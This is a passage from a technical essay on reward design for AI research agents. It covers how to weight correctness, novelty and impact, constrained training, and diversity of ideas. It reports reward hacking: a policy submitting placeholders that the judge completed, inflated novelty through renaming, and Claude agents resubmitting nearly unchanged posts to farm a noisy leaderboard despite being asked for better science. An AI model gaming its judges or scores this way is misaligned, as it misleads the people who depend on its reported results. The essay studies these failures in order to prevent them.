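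A research agent has a similar conflict when its time is limited. In a 60-minute attempt, minutes spent on repeat runs to make a result more secure can't be used to try a more original method. The table applies the model to the three illustrative error variances, assuming equal values and setting r and every C_ii to 1. Competition is the value of C_12, which is the same here for every pair of tasks.

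| Competition | Correctness | Novelty | Impact | Correctness ÷ impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.3 |

The first row shows the reliability discount, which keeps the coefficient on correctness at 0.80 however noisy the impact score is. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model lowers that coefficient, because a strong reward for correctness draws effort away from qualities that the other scores barely measure. When competition for effort is strong, the three coefficients are nearly equal.

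In GRPO, only the ratios in the last column matter, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any change that multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. To follow the model and weaken all the incentives at once, the designer would have to train for fewer steps or strengthen the penalty for drifting from the original model.

The analogy isn't exact, because a policy isn't risk-averse. But noise still harms training by reinforcing worse outputs, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. Also, nobody has measured how strongly correctness, novelty and impact compete in a research agent. Still, the model is a guide to when each rule applies. A search over finished papers can use the full reliability discount, because the papers can't change in response. In training, the discount should be milder if the qualities compete.

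Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer two remedies that don't involve the coefficients. The first is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. For research agents, this could mean training one policy heavily on running experiments correctly while a second, lightly trained policy proposes ideas. The second remedy is to restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one more, much as a gate does when it rules out invented data.

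### Why weights fitted to existing papers can fail

Training can also break the relationships on which a set of weights was based. Suppose, for illustration, that only soundness matters, and that in existing papers careful authors also write clearly. True soundness has a variance of 1, and the soundness and presentation scores each measure it with an independent error of variance 1. The best linear prediction of soundness in existing papers then gives each score a coefficient of 1/3.

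The weights estimated from existing papers, including the 1/3 on presentation, are correct for those papers. But a policy trained with these weights can learn to raise its presentation score by three points without doing sounder work. Its reward then rises by one point, while the value of its research stays the same. More data on existing papers wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise.

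*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) formalizes the problem by considering every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured on a reference policy's behaviour. The correlation places no limit on the true reward for behaviour that the reference policy never produces. Here, existing papers correspond to the reference policy's behaviour. Few human authors invent an entire dataset, so the fitted weights contain almost no information about how bad such fabrication would be.

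The reviewers' judgements are another source of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes the gap between a reward model and the labels it imitates from the gap between those labels and what people intend. A regression that reproduced every overall score perfectly would close only the first gap. Fitted weights are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the designer has to refit them to fresh judgements of the agent's own papers as training proceeds.

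### Minimum levels and adaptive weights

It is often easier to say what level of correctness is acceptable than how much novelty a point of it is worth. In the fourth procedure, the designer sets a minimum average level for a score, and training finds the weight needed to reach it. With a minimum of θ for correctness, the reward is

R = w_n N + w_i I + λC

and after each batch of outputs the training code updates the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

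λ ← max(0, λ + η(θ − average C))

η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose the minimum θ is 0.7, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 1. If a batch averages 0.5 on correctness, λ rises to 1.1. If a later batch averages 0.8, λ falls by 0.05. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, with fixed weights for "soft" objectives and a multiplier for each "hard" one. Once λ settles, it also measures how much weighted novelty and impact the agent gives up for a little more correctness.

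In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to keep a model from pushing a reward too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling the original reply in wording and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures as the true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose until the reward reached a level they called the proxy point, then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points found separately.

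Moskovitz and colleagues then set these levels as targets and used closeness to the original model as the main objective. μ-PPO treated each level as a minimum. ξ-PPO treated it as an exact target and allowed negative multipliers, so that a score above its target was pushed back down. Both did better than training with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights were chosen from ten preliminary runs, the same number used to find the targets. ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end, possibly because the intent score drifted above its turning point under μ-PPO.

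The adaptive weights also held up better when training lasted three times as long. The fixed weights that a sweep finds best for a short run can be wrong for a longer one. Copying the final multipliers into a new run as fixed weights may not work either, because changing the weights during training is part of the method.

Setting the targets 10% too low or too high led to worse results, and finding good targets required access to the true quality measure. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation with a search that adjusted the targets within a single run, but it still needed that measure. For a research agent, the equivalent would be regular expert reviews or replications. The experiment was very small and used an old model, two rewards and no human ratings.

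Its most useful lesson for research may be to set upper limits as well as minimums. A designer who trusts a citation forecast only up to a certain value could cap its contribution to the reward at that value, while still requiring a minimum level of correctness.

A minimum average is much weaker than a gate on each paper. A policy can average 0.7 on correctness by writing seven flawless papers and three worthless ones, so checks for invented data should still apply to every paper. The multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a language model as the reward model, and found that the function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 left them high for too long after the policy had met its target. Clipping them to that range instead made them respond faster.

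*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also raises a theoretical objection, that the usual guarantees apply to an average over the policies that training passes through, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy violates the limit. This avoids multipliers that swing up and down, but the size of the penalty is another coefficient the designer has to choose.

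### Who should choose the values

Each procedure still depends on someone's judgment. Regression reproduces the values of the reviewers who supplied the data, and a sweep needs someone to pick a point on the curve. The designer has to supply starting values for the reliability discount and set minimum levels for the multipliers. Engineers can estimate the noise in a citation forecast, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many false results are acceptable in exchange for one important discovery.

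That choice should belong to the people who will rely on the research and bear the consequences of its errors. For a company's drug-discovery agent, they include the scientists who will spend months testing its proposals and the clinicians responsible for patients' safety. For an agent that publishes its papers, they include funders and the researchers in the field who will have to review and replicate its work. Lu and colleagues withdrew their AI-generated papers after peer review because they thought the scientific community had not yet set clear standards for disclosing and evaluating such work. Such standards could include a minimum level of correctness.

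A designer can learn how people weigh novelty, correctness and impact without asking them for exact numbers. The designer can show them pairs of papers produced under different weights, or ask what share of an agent's claims must survive replication before they would use its work. The designer should then publish the weights based on these answers separately from the discounts for unreliable scores. If impact has a coefficient of 0.25, readers need to know whether the field cares little about impact or can't measure it well, because a better judge would help only in the second case.

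## What happens when novelty or impact weighs too much

Training favours whatever changes raise the reward most easily. When novelty has a large weight, the easy changes include renaming an old method, combining ideas for no good reason, and making claims that no experiment could contradict. When impact has a large weight, the easy changes include switching to a popular topic, claiming more than the evidence supports, and writing more persuasively.

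A change to a paper raises the total reward only if its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. The table gives illustrative effects for four such changes and the resulting change in reward under three sets of weights, listed in the order novelty, correctness, impact.

| Change | Effect on scores | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name for an old method | Novelty +0.3 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
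| Odd, badly supported combination | Novelty +0.4, correctness −0.3 | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| More persuasive wording | Impact +0.3 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Claim broader than the evidence | Impact +0.4, correctness −0.2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.14 |

New names and persuasive wording raise the total reward under all three sets of weights because they don't lower the other scores. A smaller coefficient weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, so the designer needs a scorer that ignores the wording. The odd combination raises the total reward only if 0.4 w_n is greater than 0.3 w_c, or equivalently, if the novelty coefficient is more than three-quarters of the correctness coefficient. Changing the weights would help in this case because they cause the problem.

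An untestable claim can belong to either kind. The agent loses no reward for it if the correctness judge looks only for contradictions, but loses a lot if the judge checks whether any result could prove it wrong.

### Two invented papers

Suppose a prompt asks for a way to make an image classifier work on blurred photographs. A policy trained with too much weight on novelty might write this (both examples here are made up):

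> Tidal Erosion Networks treat each layer of a classifier as a coastline. An erosion coefficient wears down every connection a little at each training step, so that only tide-proof features remain. Robustness emerges once the layers reach phase harmony.

Without the coastal vocabulary, the method is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight in the network slightly at each training step. A reader can recognise trivial novelty by restating the method in ordinary terms and checking whether anything unfamiliar is left. Another sign is that nobody can measure "phase harmony" separately from the result it is supposed to explain, so if the classifier still fails on blurred photographs, a lack of harmony can always serve as the explanation.

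Too much weight on impact might produce this instead:

> Unreliable perception is the main obstacle to trustworthy AI agents. We present a general framework that makes visual systems dependable in medicine, transport and disaster relief, and opens the way to safe autonomy at scale.

The experiment behind it adds blurred copies of photographs to one classifier's training data and gains 0.4 points on one benchmark. It involves no agents, medical images or vehicles. The sentences about importance would fit almost any paper on computer vision. Without them, only a familiar technique is left, with a gain that might disappear with a different random seed.

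Good papers can also show some of these signs. A new term is useful if it names something researchers can measure, and topics are often popular because they matter. But language-model judges are bad at telling these good papers from weak ones, since their novelty ratings barely agree with experts', and a predictor trained on citations learns a lot from the topic alone.

### Policies that exploited their judges

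*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme case in research training. A model with 14 billion parameters was trained to propose methods for research questions taken from conference papers. The judge saw each proposal alongside the real paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's core method and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues chose this design because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty.

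The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. By then the policy was writing a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which had the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared it with the abstract, and found a match. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading the rewarded outputs. They also found milder exploits, including ideas that were too long, too vague, or very specific but irrelevant.

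The researchers tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge. In the final version, two "analyst" models break the proposal and the abstract into their methodological parts and debate whether these match, and a third model gives the verdict. The researchers instructed the analysts not to supply an idea when the proposal contains only a placeholder. They compared their judges on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts, including ideas from runs with reward hacking.

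| Judge | Rewarded ideas that really matched | Real matches that earned a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 58% | 69% |
| One language-model verdict | 85% | 49% |
| Staged novelty review, modelled on peer review | 90% | 42% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% |

The staged review prevented some exploits but introduced new ways to manipulate the novelty judgement.

The 100% precision is uncertain. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches, so the final judge rewarded only about 17 of them. With 17 correct verdicts out of 17, the true error rate could be as high as about 16%. The researchers also used these ideas to choose the judge, and training a policy against it may expose errors that don't appear in a fixed set of examples.

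Strictness has a drawback too. Suppose one proposal in ten is a real match. A judge that rewards 30% of real matches then rewards 3% of all proposals. About 78% of groups of eight contain no rewarded proposal, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Salimi and colleagues accept this, arguing that missing a good idea does less harm than rewarding a fake one.

In the final evaluation, experts scored ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model, choosing the most novel of its own ten attempts, scored 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model. It also scored higher for expected effectiveness (3.38 versus 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). Training with the repaired reward therefore seems to have improved the policy in useful ways.

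### Plain rewriting and penalties

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, designed a reward to resist both renaming and persuasive wording. They trained separate reward models to predict how each of five raters would score a research idea. Two raters were PhD researchers and three were language models. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain, restrained language without changing its scientific content. The full reward is

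R = taste − Σ (4 − s_d)/4 − format penalty − length penalty

Here taste is the predicted rating. A separate quality judge gives scores s_d, from 0 to 4, for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Under its instructions, renaming a method or merely changing its application isn't a new contribution, and importance doesn't depend on a project's breadth or promotional wording.

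An idea that only repackages earlier work scores 0 for novelty and loses a full point. That is a heavy penalty, because training raised the average taste score by only 0.57 to 1.13 points for the three language-model raters. The taste scale runs from 0 to 7 for those raters and from −2 to 2 for the human raters, so the same penalties may carry quite different weights for each group.

Gu and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time from the policy trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters. For 76 research requests, Terra then chose between ideas from the reduced and full versions.

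| Part removed | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| Quality judge, with its five penalties | 69 of 76 (90.8%) |
| Taste reward model | 51 of 76 (67.1%) |
| Plain rewriting | 45 of 76 (59.2%) |

Without the quality judge, the policy was trained almost entirely to score well on a model of Terra's ratings, and Terra rejected its ideas nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that the predicted taste score was a poor target on its own. The evidence for rewriting is much weaker, since a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Rewriting also protects only the taste score from persuasive wording. The quality judge reads the original text, so such wording could still reduce its penalties.

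These comparisons measure Terra's preferences, which aren't the same as research quality. The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own policies with those of GPT-4.1, a much older model. One preferred the policy's ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30. Neither result is clearly different from an even split.

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to improve an idea over several drafts. As another safeguard, one language model comments on each draft and a different one scores it, so the policy can't earn reward just by echoing the comments. The policy can still learn which features raise its scores, and Fan and colleagues found that length affected them. They now penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000.

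Each draft's reward is its score minus the previous draft's score. If the scorer is consistent, these differences add up to the last score minus the first, so a worse first draft raises the total reward as much as a better last one.

### Chasing a judge's score without training

Agents can also exploit a judge during a single project, even when their weights don't change. A small observational report on automated alignment research describes three projects in which several Claude agents worked in parallel for hours. The agents submitted findings, read one another's work and saw their scores on a shared leaderboard.

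In one project, agents had to gather evidence for a given thesis about the AI safety community and write a blog post arguing for it, which language-model judges scored. Over about 150 submissions, the agents hardly changed the post except for its wording and sentence order. They had concluded that the judges' scores were noisy, and they resubmitted the same text hoping for a lucky score.

Repeated submissions tend to raise an agent's leaderboard score even if the text never changes, because the leaderboard keeps the highest score. The researchers asked for better science, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A rerun with a different Claude model had a similar result. One agent that had restarted with a fresh context began gathering new data, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

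In another project, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and then devised harder tests for themselves. The researchers considered this their most successful run, and a repeat had a similar outcome.

Three projects with no control group can't establish what caused the difference. The blog-post task also fixed its conclusion in advance, which the researchers suspect may have encouraged the agents to treat misrepresentation as acceptable. Part of the analysis relied on the agents' own accounts of their goals, which may be inaccurate. Still, the blog post shows how an agent can keep raising a judged score while adding almost nothing to the research.

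### What scientists' incentives predict

People have worked under rewards for novelty for much longer than research agents have. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, model a scientist with a fixed budget who wants to get the most career value from it. The scientist decides how much of the budget to spend on exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and how large to make each one. The rest goes to confirmatory studies, which test earlier findings. The career value is

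V = γN_E + 1 − e^(−φ(N_E + N_C))

N_E and N_C are the numbers of exploratory and confirmatory papers published. γ is the extra weight on each novel finding, and φ controls how quickly additional papers stop adding value. In the model, journals publish an exploratory study only if its result is statistically significant.

When Higginson and Munafò raise γ and hold everything else fixed, the best strategy shifts towards exploratory studies with small samples. Once γ is high enough, more than half of the published papers reach wrong conclusions.

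A simpler example shows why small studies can produce more significant results for the same budget. Suppose that one hypothesis in five is true, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses give significant results. A budget can fund either 10 large studies with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) or 50 small ones with 15% power. On average, the large studies produce 2 significant results, of which 0.4 are false, and the small ones produce 3.5, of which 2 are false. These budgets are illustrative, and the example ignores the model's assumption that journals are more likely to accept larger studies.

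| Expected result | 10 large studies | 50 small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects found | 10 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 1.6 | 50 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 1.5 |
| False positives | 10 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 50 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 2.0 |
| Publishable novel findings | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The small studies yield 75% more novel findings than the large ones, but these include slightly fewer real effects and five times as many false ones. A scientist rewarded for each novel finding should choose the small studies, even though readers would learn more from the large ones.

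The optimal statistical power is about 15% in one of the paper's settings, where γ is 0.09, and about 20% in another, where γ is 0.055. Because φ also differs between these settings, γ may not account for the whole difference in power. Higginson and Munafò recommend reducing both γ and φ. They also find that stricter requirements for sample size and significance help up to a point, beyond which scientists almost stop looking for new effects and the total value of research falls.

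In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) show that research methods can get worse without any scientist calculating the best strategy. They simulate laboratories competing under incentives to publish, and *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarises the set-up. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* explains that if successful researchers pass on their methods, and less rigorous methods produce more papers, the less rigorous methods spread even when no one is trying to exploit the system. Adding replication to the simulation doesn't stop the decline, according to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of research in the behavioural sciences and found that statistical power had not improved, despite repeated criticism.

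In their simulation, a laboratory gains twice as much from publishing a novel result as from publishing a replication. The simulation is relevant to research agents because GRPO also makes high-scoring methods more common. A policy's work can become less rigorous without any intention to deceive. An agent with a fixed computing budget also faces the trade-off between many small experiments and a few large ones.

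Other parts of the models apply less easily to research agents. Scientists in these models gain by publishing more papers, while a research agent usually gets a separate reward for each paper. So the agent has no reason to prefer small studies unless it can run many of them within one attempt and report the one that worked, or unless a search keeps only the agent's best output. The designer also controls the publication rule, and can give full credit to a well-run experiment that finds no effect. A complete log also shows how many experiments the agent tried, and journals rarely have this information about human authors.

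### Whether the coefficient is to blame

There is good evidence that policies exploit judges, but the claim that a particular weight caused the problem is usually an inference, because few studies change the weight on novelty or impact while keeping everything else the same.

*Debate as Reward* shows how easily that inference could be wrong. Its reward had no separate term for novelty, only one for matching a published paper, yet training had the effects one might expect from too much weight on novelty. The table gives a language model's ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, of ideas for questions from the ICLR 2024 conference.

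| Rating | Untrained model | Trained model | Trained model, most novel of ten ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, scored separately | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| Feasibility, scored separately | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Novelty, compared with other systems | 1.15 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Feasibility, compared with other systems | 5.00 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The last column is closer to a test of the weight on novelty. The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question, then picked one on novelty alone, with explicit instructions to ignore feasibility. Feasibility, scored separately, still rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on all three sets of questions in the study. Choosing among ten ideas optimizes against a judge much less strongly than training does, and the model may have picked its best-written idea. But the result is a reason not to assume that more weight on novelty always lowers feasibility.

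The earlier sweep, in which feasibility fell as a novelty control increased, suggests the opposite. But it changed the control on a model that was already trained, and GPT-4 judged the results. In *TIGER*, removing the quality judge effectively sets five coefficients to zero at once, so nobody can tell whether the penalty for repackaged work mattered more than the one for misrepresenting the literature. Higginson and Munafò vary only the weight, but in a mathematical model.

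To test this directly, researchers could train the same starting model several times with the same judges, changing only the coefficient on novelty. Experts who didn't know the coefficients would count renamed methods and badly supported combinations in the resulting papers. If the reasoning behind the first table is right, renamed methods should appear at every positive coefficient, and sooner at higher ones, while badly supported combinations should become common only above some threshold.

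A designer who sees trivial novelty can rewrite the suspect papers in plain language and rescore them. If their novelty scores fall sharply, the judge was rewarding the wording, and lowering the novelty coefficient would not fix that. If the scores change little but the papers are badly supported, the coefficient is a more likely cause.

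## What happens when measured performance weighs too much

A designer who distrusts judges may choose to reward only measured experimental results. Persuasive prose can't raise that score directly, but training can still drift towards ideas that are easy to run and reliably adequate. The reward gives no weight to novelty, and scoring failed runs as zero unintentionally favours simple ideas.

### Training on execution results

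The main evidence comes from Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built an automated executor that turns a written idea into a measured result:

1. A language model reads the idea and the baseline code, and writes ten candidate code changes in parallel. It can revise each one up to twice if it doesn't fit the baseline code. The first change that fits goes forward.
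2. A scheduler finds free GPUs for the modified program.
3. A worker runs the experiment and records the result.

The executor handled two tasks. In the post-training task, ideas had to improve on GRPO for training a small mathematics model. The reward was the model's highest validation accuracy during the run, and the baseline was 48.0%. In the pre-training task, ideas had to reduce the loss (prediction error) that a small language model reached in 25 minutes of training. The reward was 1/loss, and the baseline loss was 3.255.

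Si and colleagues also protected the evaluation. The executor had no access to the validation code in the post-training task. In the pre-training task, they fixed the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time. Several times during early development, ideas had changed the model in ways that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, with groups of 256 ideas for post-training and 128 for pre-training. An idea received zero reward if its code failed.

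| Result of training | Post-training task | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (40 epochs) | 0.246 (68 epochs) |
| Best reward in each epoch | No clear rise | No clear rise |

In the pre-training task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. One replaced the model's normalisation method with another standard one, and the other averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. The policy's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter in both tasks. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning more often failed to run than those with the shortest, probably because they were more complex.

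### The hidden weight on ease

The average could have risen without any idea getting better. If every working post-training idea had only matched the baseline of 0.48, an average reward of 0.253 would mean that 53% of ideas ran, and 0.343 would mean that 71% did. The same calculation for pre-training gives 63% and 80%.

An illustrative case shows why training favours simple ideas:

| Idea | Reward if it runs | Chance that it runs | Average reward |
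|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.60 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Simple | 0.48 | 95% | 0.46 |

The complex idea is better by 0.12, but its average reward is about half that of the simple one. The reward in effect multiplies an idea's value by its chance of running, although the designer included no term for ease.

The imbalance was even greater in the pre-training task. The baseline earned 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best idea from a separate search had a loss of 3.1407, so it would earn 0.318. A failed run therefore lowered the reward by about 27 times as much as that improvement raised it. An idea this good would have to run successfully about 96% as often as a baseline-level idea to earn the same average reward.

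Whether a run fails also depends as much on the programmer as on the idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. Better implementation would reduce the hidden weight on ease. If each of three attempts at the complex idea had an independent 40% chance of running, at least one would run 78% of the time, and the idea's average reward would rise to 0.47. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller.

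It is unclear whether to fix the executor or the training objective first. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used this experiment to test how language models choose the next research step. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that execution was solved because over 90% of ideas ran in some conditions, so it chose to change the objective. The test's reference answer, attributed to the original authors, was to improve the executor. Both changes seem necessary, because even with a perfect executor the policy would still maximise its average result.

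### Failed remedies and a successful search

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task:

- They varied the prompt by adding ideas from the previous epoch along with their results. This brought no significant improvement.
- They added a bonus for length, capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. The cap was higher than the average accuracy reward at the start of training, so length could earn as much as a typical idea.
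- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those from the previous epoch. Similarity stayed steady and the accuracy reward rose, but not noticeably faster than without the penalty.

They stopped all three trials early, so the trials don't rule out a benefit from longer training or different settings.

An evolutionary search with the same executor did much better. In each epoch after the first, a language model wrote some variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline and some ideas meant to differ from a sample of earlier ones. The split began even, then shifted towards variants. On the post-training task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4%, compared with the baseline's 48.0%. On the pre-training task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a recipe that reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, though the best human recipe took 2.1 minutes.

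A search can tolerate many failures, because a failed idea wastes computation but doesn't make similar ideas less likely in future. The comparison between search and training wasn't fair, though, because the search used stronger models than Qwen3-30B and the 69.4% result depended on careful tuning of settings. Only Opus kept improving as the search went on; Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

### Why expected reward narrows a policy

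Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that narrowing follows from the objective itself. Suppose the policy produces idea i with probability p_i, and a_i is the idea's reward minus the policy's average reward. Under idealised training, the balance between two ideas changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

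The policy's current habits therefore affect what it learns. Here is an illustrative policy with an average reward of 0.37:

| Idea | Probability p | Reward | Advantage a | p × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.13 | +0.078 |
| Bold | 0.05 | 0.70 | +0.33 | +0.017 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.27 | −0.095 |

The bold idea is the best, but training initially favors the simple idea because the policy already produces it 12 times as often. With exact updates, the bold idea would eventually catch up, since the simple idea's advantage turns negative once the average reward passes 0.50. In a real run with limited samples, the policy may have stopped producing the bold idea by then.

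Sinha and colleagues go further and claim that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this, because equal rewards make every advantage zero and the probabilities stop changing. Random variation between samples can still push a real policy towards one of several equally good ideas.

Sinha and colleagues' correction divides each reward by the idea's frequency, which is the fraction of the group that shares it. Suppose a group of eight contains six simple ideas, one bold and one poor. The simple ideas each get 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, the bold one gets 0.70 / 0.125 = 5.6, and the poor one gets 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.8. Frequency no longer helps an idea, but the poor idea now scores higher than the simple ones. To limit this, they set a minimum frequency. With a minimum of 0.2, the poor idea gets only 0.5.

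Without that minimum, the correction has a stable point where each idea's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, these probabilities are 54% for the bold idea, 38% for the simple one and 8% for the poor one.

The correction worked well on puzzles with many valid answers. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% in a genetics-style logic task. In one molecule-design task, the model trained with the correction found 1,580 distinct molecules scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for an established method.

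Research ideas are harder because no two are worded quite the same, so somebody has to decide which count as the same idea. Proportional sampling also works badly when mediocre ideas are plentiful. If two kinds of idea are worth 0.6 each and a hundred are worth 0.1 each, the two good kinds together get only about 11% of the probability. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to continuous outcomes, so they don't have to be sorted into separate kinds, but many mediocre ideas can still outweigh a few good ones.

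### The average and the best result

Whether a narrow policy is a problem depends on how people will use its ideas. A company that acts on every proposal needs a good average, while a laboratory that tests a hundred ideas and develops one cares mainly about the best one.

Suppose two policies produce ideas whose values follow normal distributions. The safe policy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, and the bold policy has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

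| Number of ideas | Expected best, safe policy | Expected best, bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The bold policy is better for a laboratory that can test at least seven ideas and keep the best. But training on expected reward favors the safe policy, no matter how many ideas the laboratory can test.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPU programming. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, writing one that takes 1,900 microseconds may require a breakthrough, but a reward based on speed gives the two programs nearly the same score.

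### Rewarding the best of a batch

One alternative is to maximise the expected highest reward among K outputs, an objective called max@K. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies how to train on it. A simple method credits each output with the amount by which it raises the best score in the batch. If four ideas score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, the last gets 0.30 and the others get nothing.

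Under this objective, the complex idea that runs 40% of the time does much better. It has a 98% chance of running at least once in eight independent attempts, so its expected best reward is 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the simple idea.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a smoother version in a method called TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem while trying to solve it. The objective is

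J = log E[exp(βR)]

where β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, dividing J by β gives a quantity that approaches the average reward when β is close to zero and the maximum when β is very large. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + βσ²/2. The bold policy above therefore overtakes the safe one when β exceeds about 10.7. In practice, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small one gave too little signal later, so they adjusted it automatically.

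Their method also keeps an archive of earlier solutions to build on. It chooses which solution to start from mainly by the best result each has led to so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Using the open model gpt-oss-120b, they compared the method with simply drawing 25,600 samples, the same number the method used.

| Task | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
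|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| GPU program on an A100, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Bound for Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Bound for the second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

The method set records on the first three tasks but not the fourth. This is good evidence that training can improve the best result, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the archive. The tasks also have precise scores and a clear goal, which most research questions lack.

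Rewarding the best of a batch doesn't guarantee variety. In a maze experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such method, PKPO, solved 74.5% of mazes on the first attempt but only 77.9% within 256 attempts, having mostly learned one way to solve each maze. The paper's own method, MaxRL, solved 84.4% on the first attempt and 94.3% within 256. *CURIO* (2026) warns that favouring high rewards too strongly can also stop exploration of directions that look poor at first, and adds a bonus for steps whose effects are hard to predict.

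### Diversity within a batch

A designer can instead ask for several good ideas that differ. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal of scientific discovery as finding k high-scoring candidates, each at least a minimum distance from the others. The minimum distance is useful partly because the score is an imperfect proxy. If the top candidate's score is wrong, its close variants will probably fail too.

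It is hard to measure how much ideas differ in what they do. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to suggest code improvements and rewarded them using a verifier that predicts whether a change will help. Training with GRPO changed measures of variety in wording by 2% to 8%, but measures of variety in method by 18% to 29%. A penalty on shared words, like the one Si and colleagues tried, could easily miss such a change in method.

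A more accurate verifier narrowed the range of ideas further. As its accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Making the verifier more accurate therefore doesn't remove the need to reward variety.

The remedy of Zou and colleagues works on families of methods:

1. Label each idea with its family.
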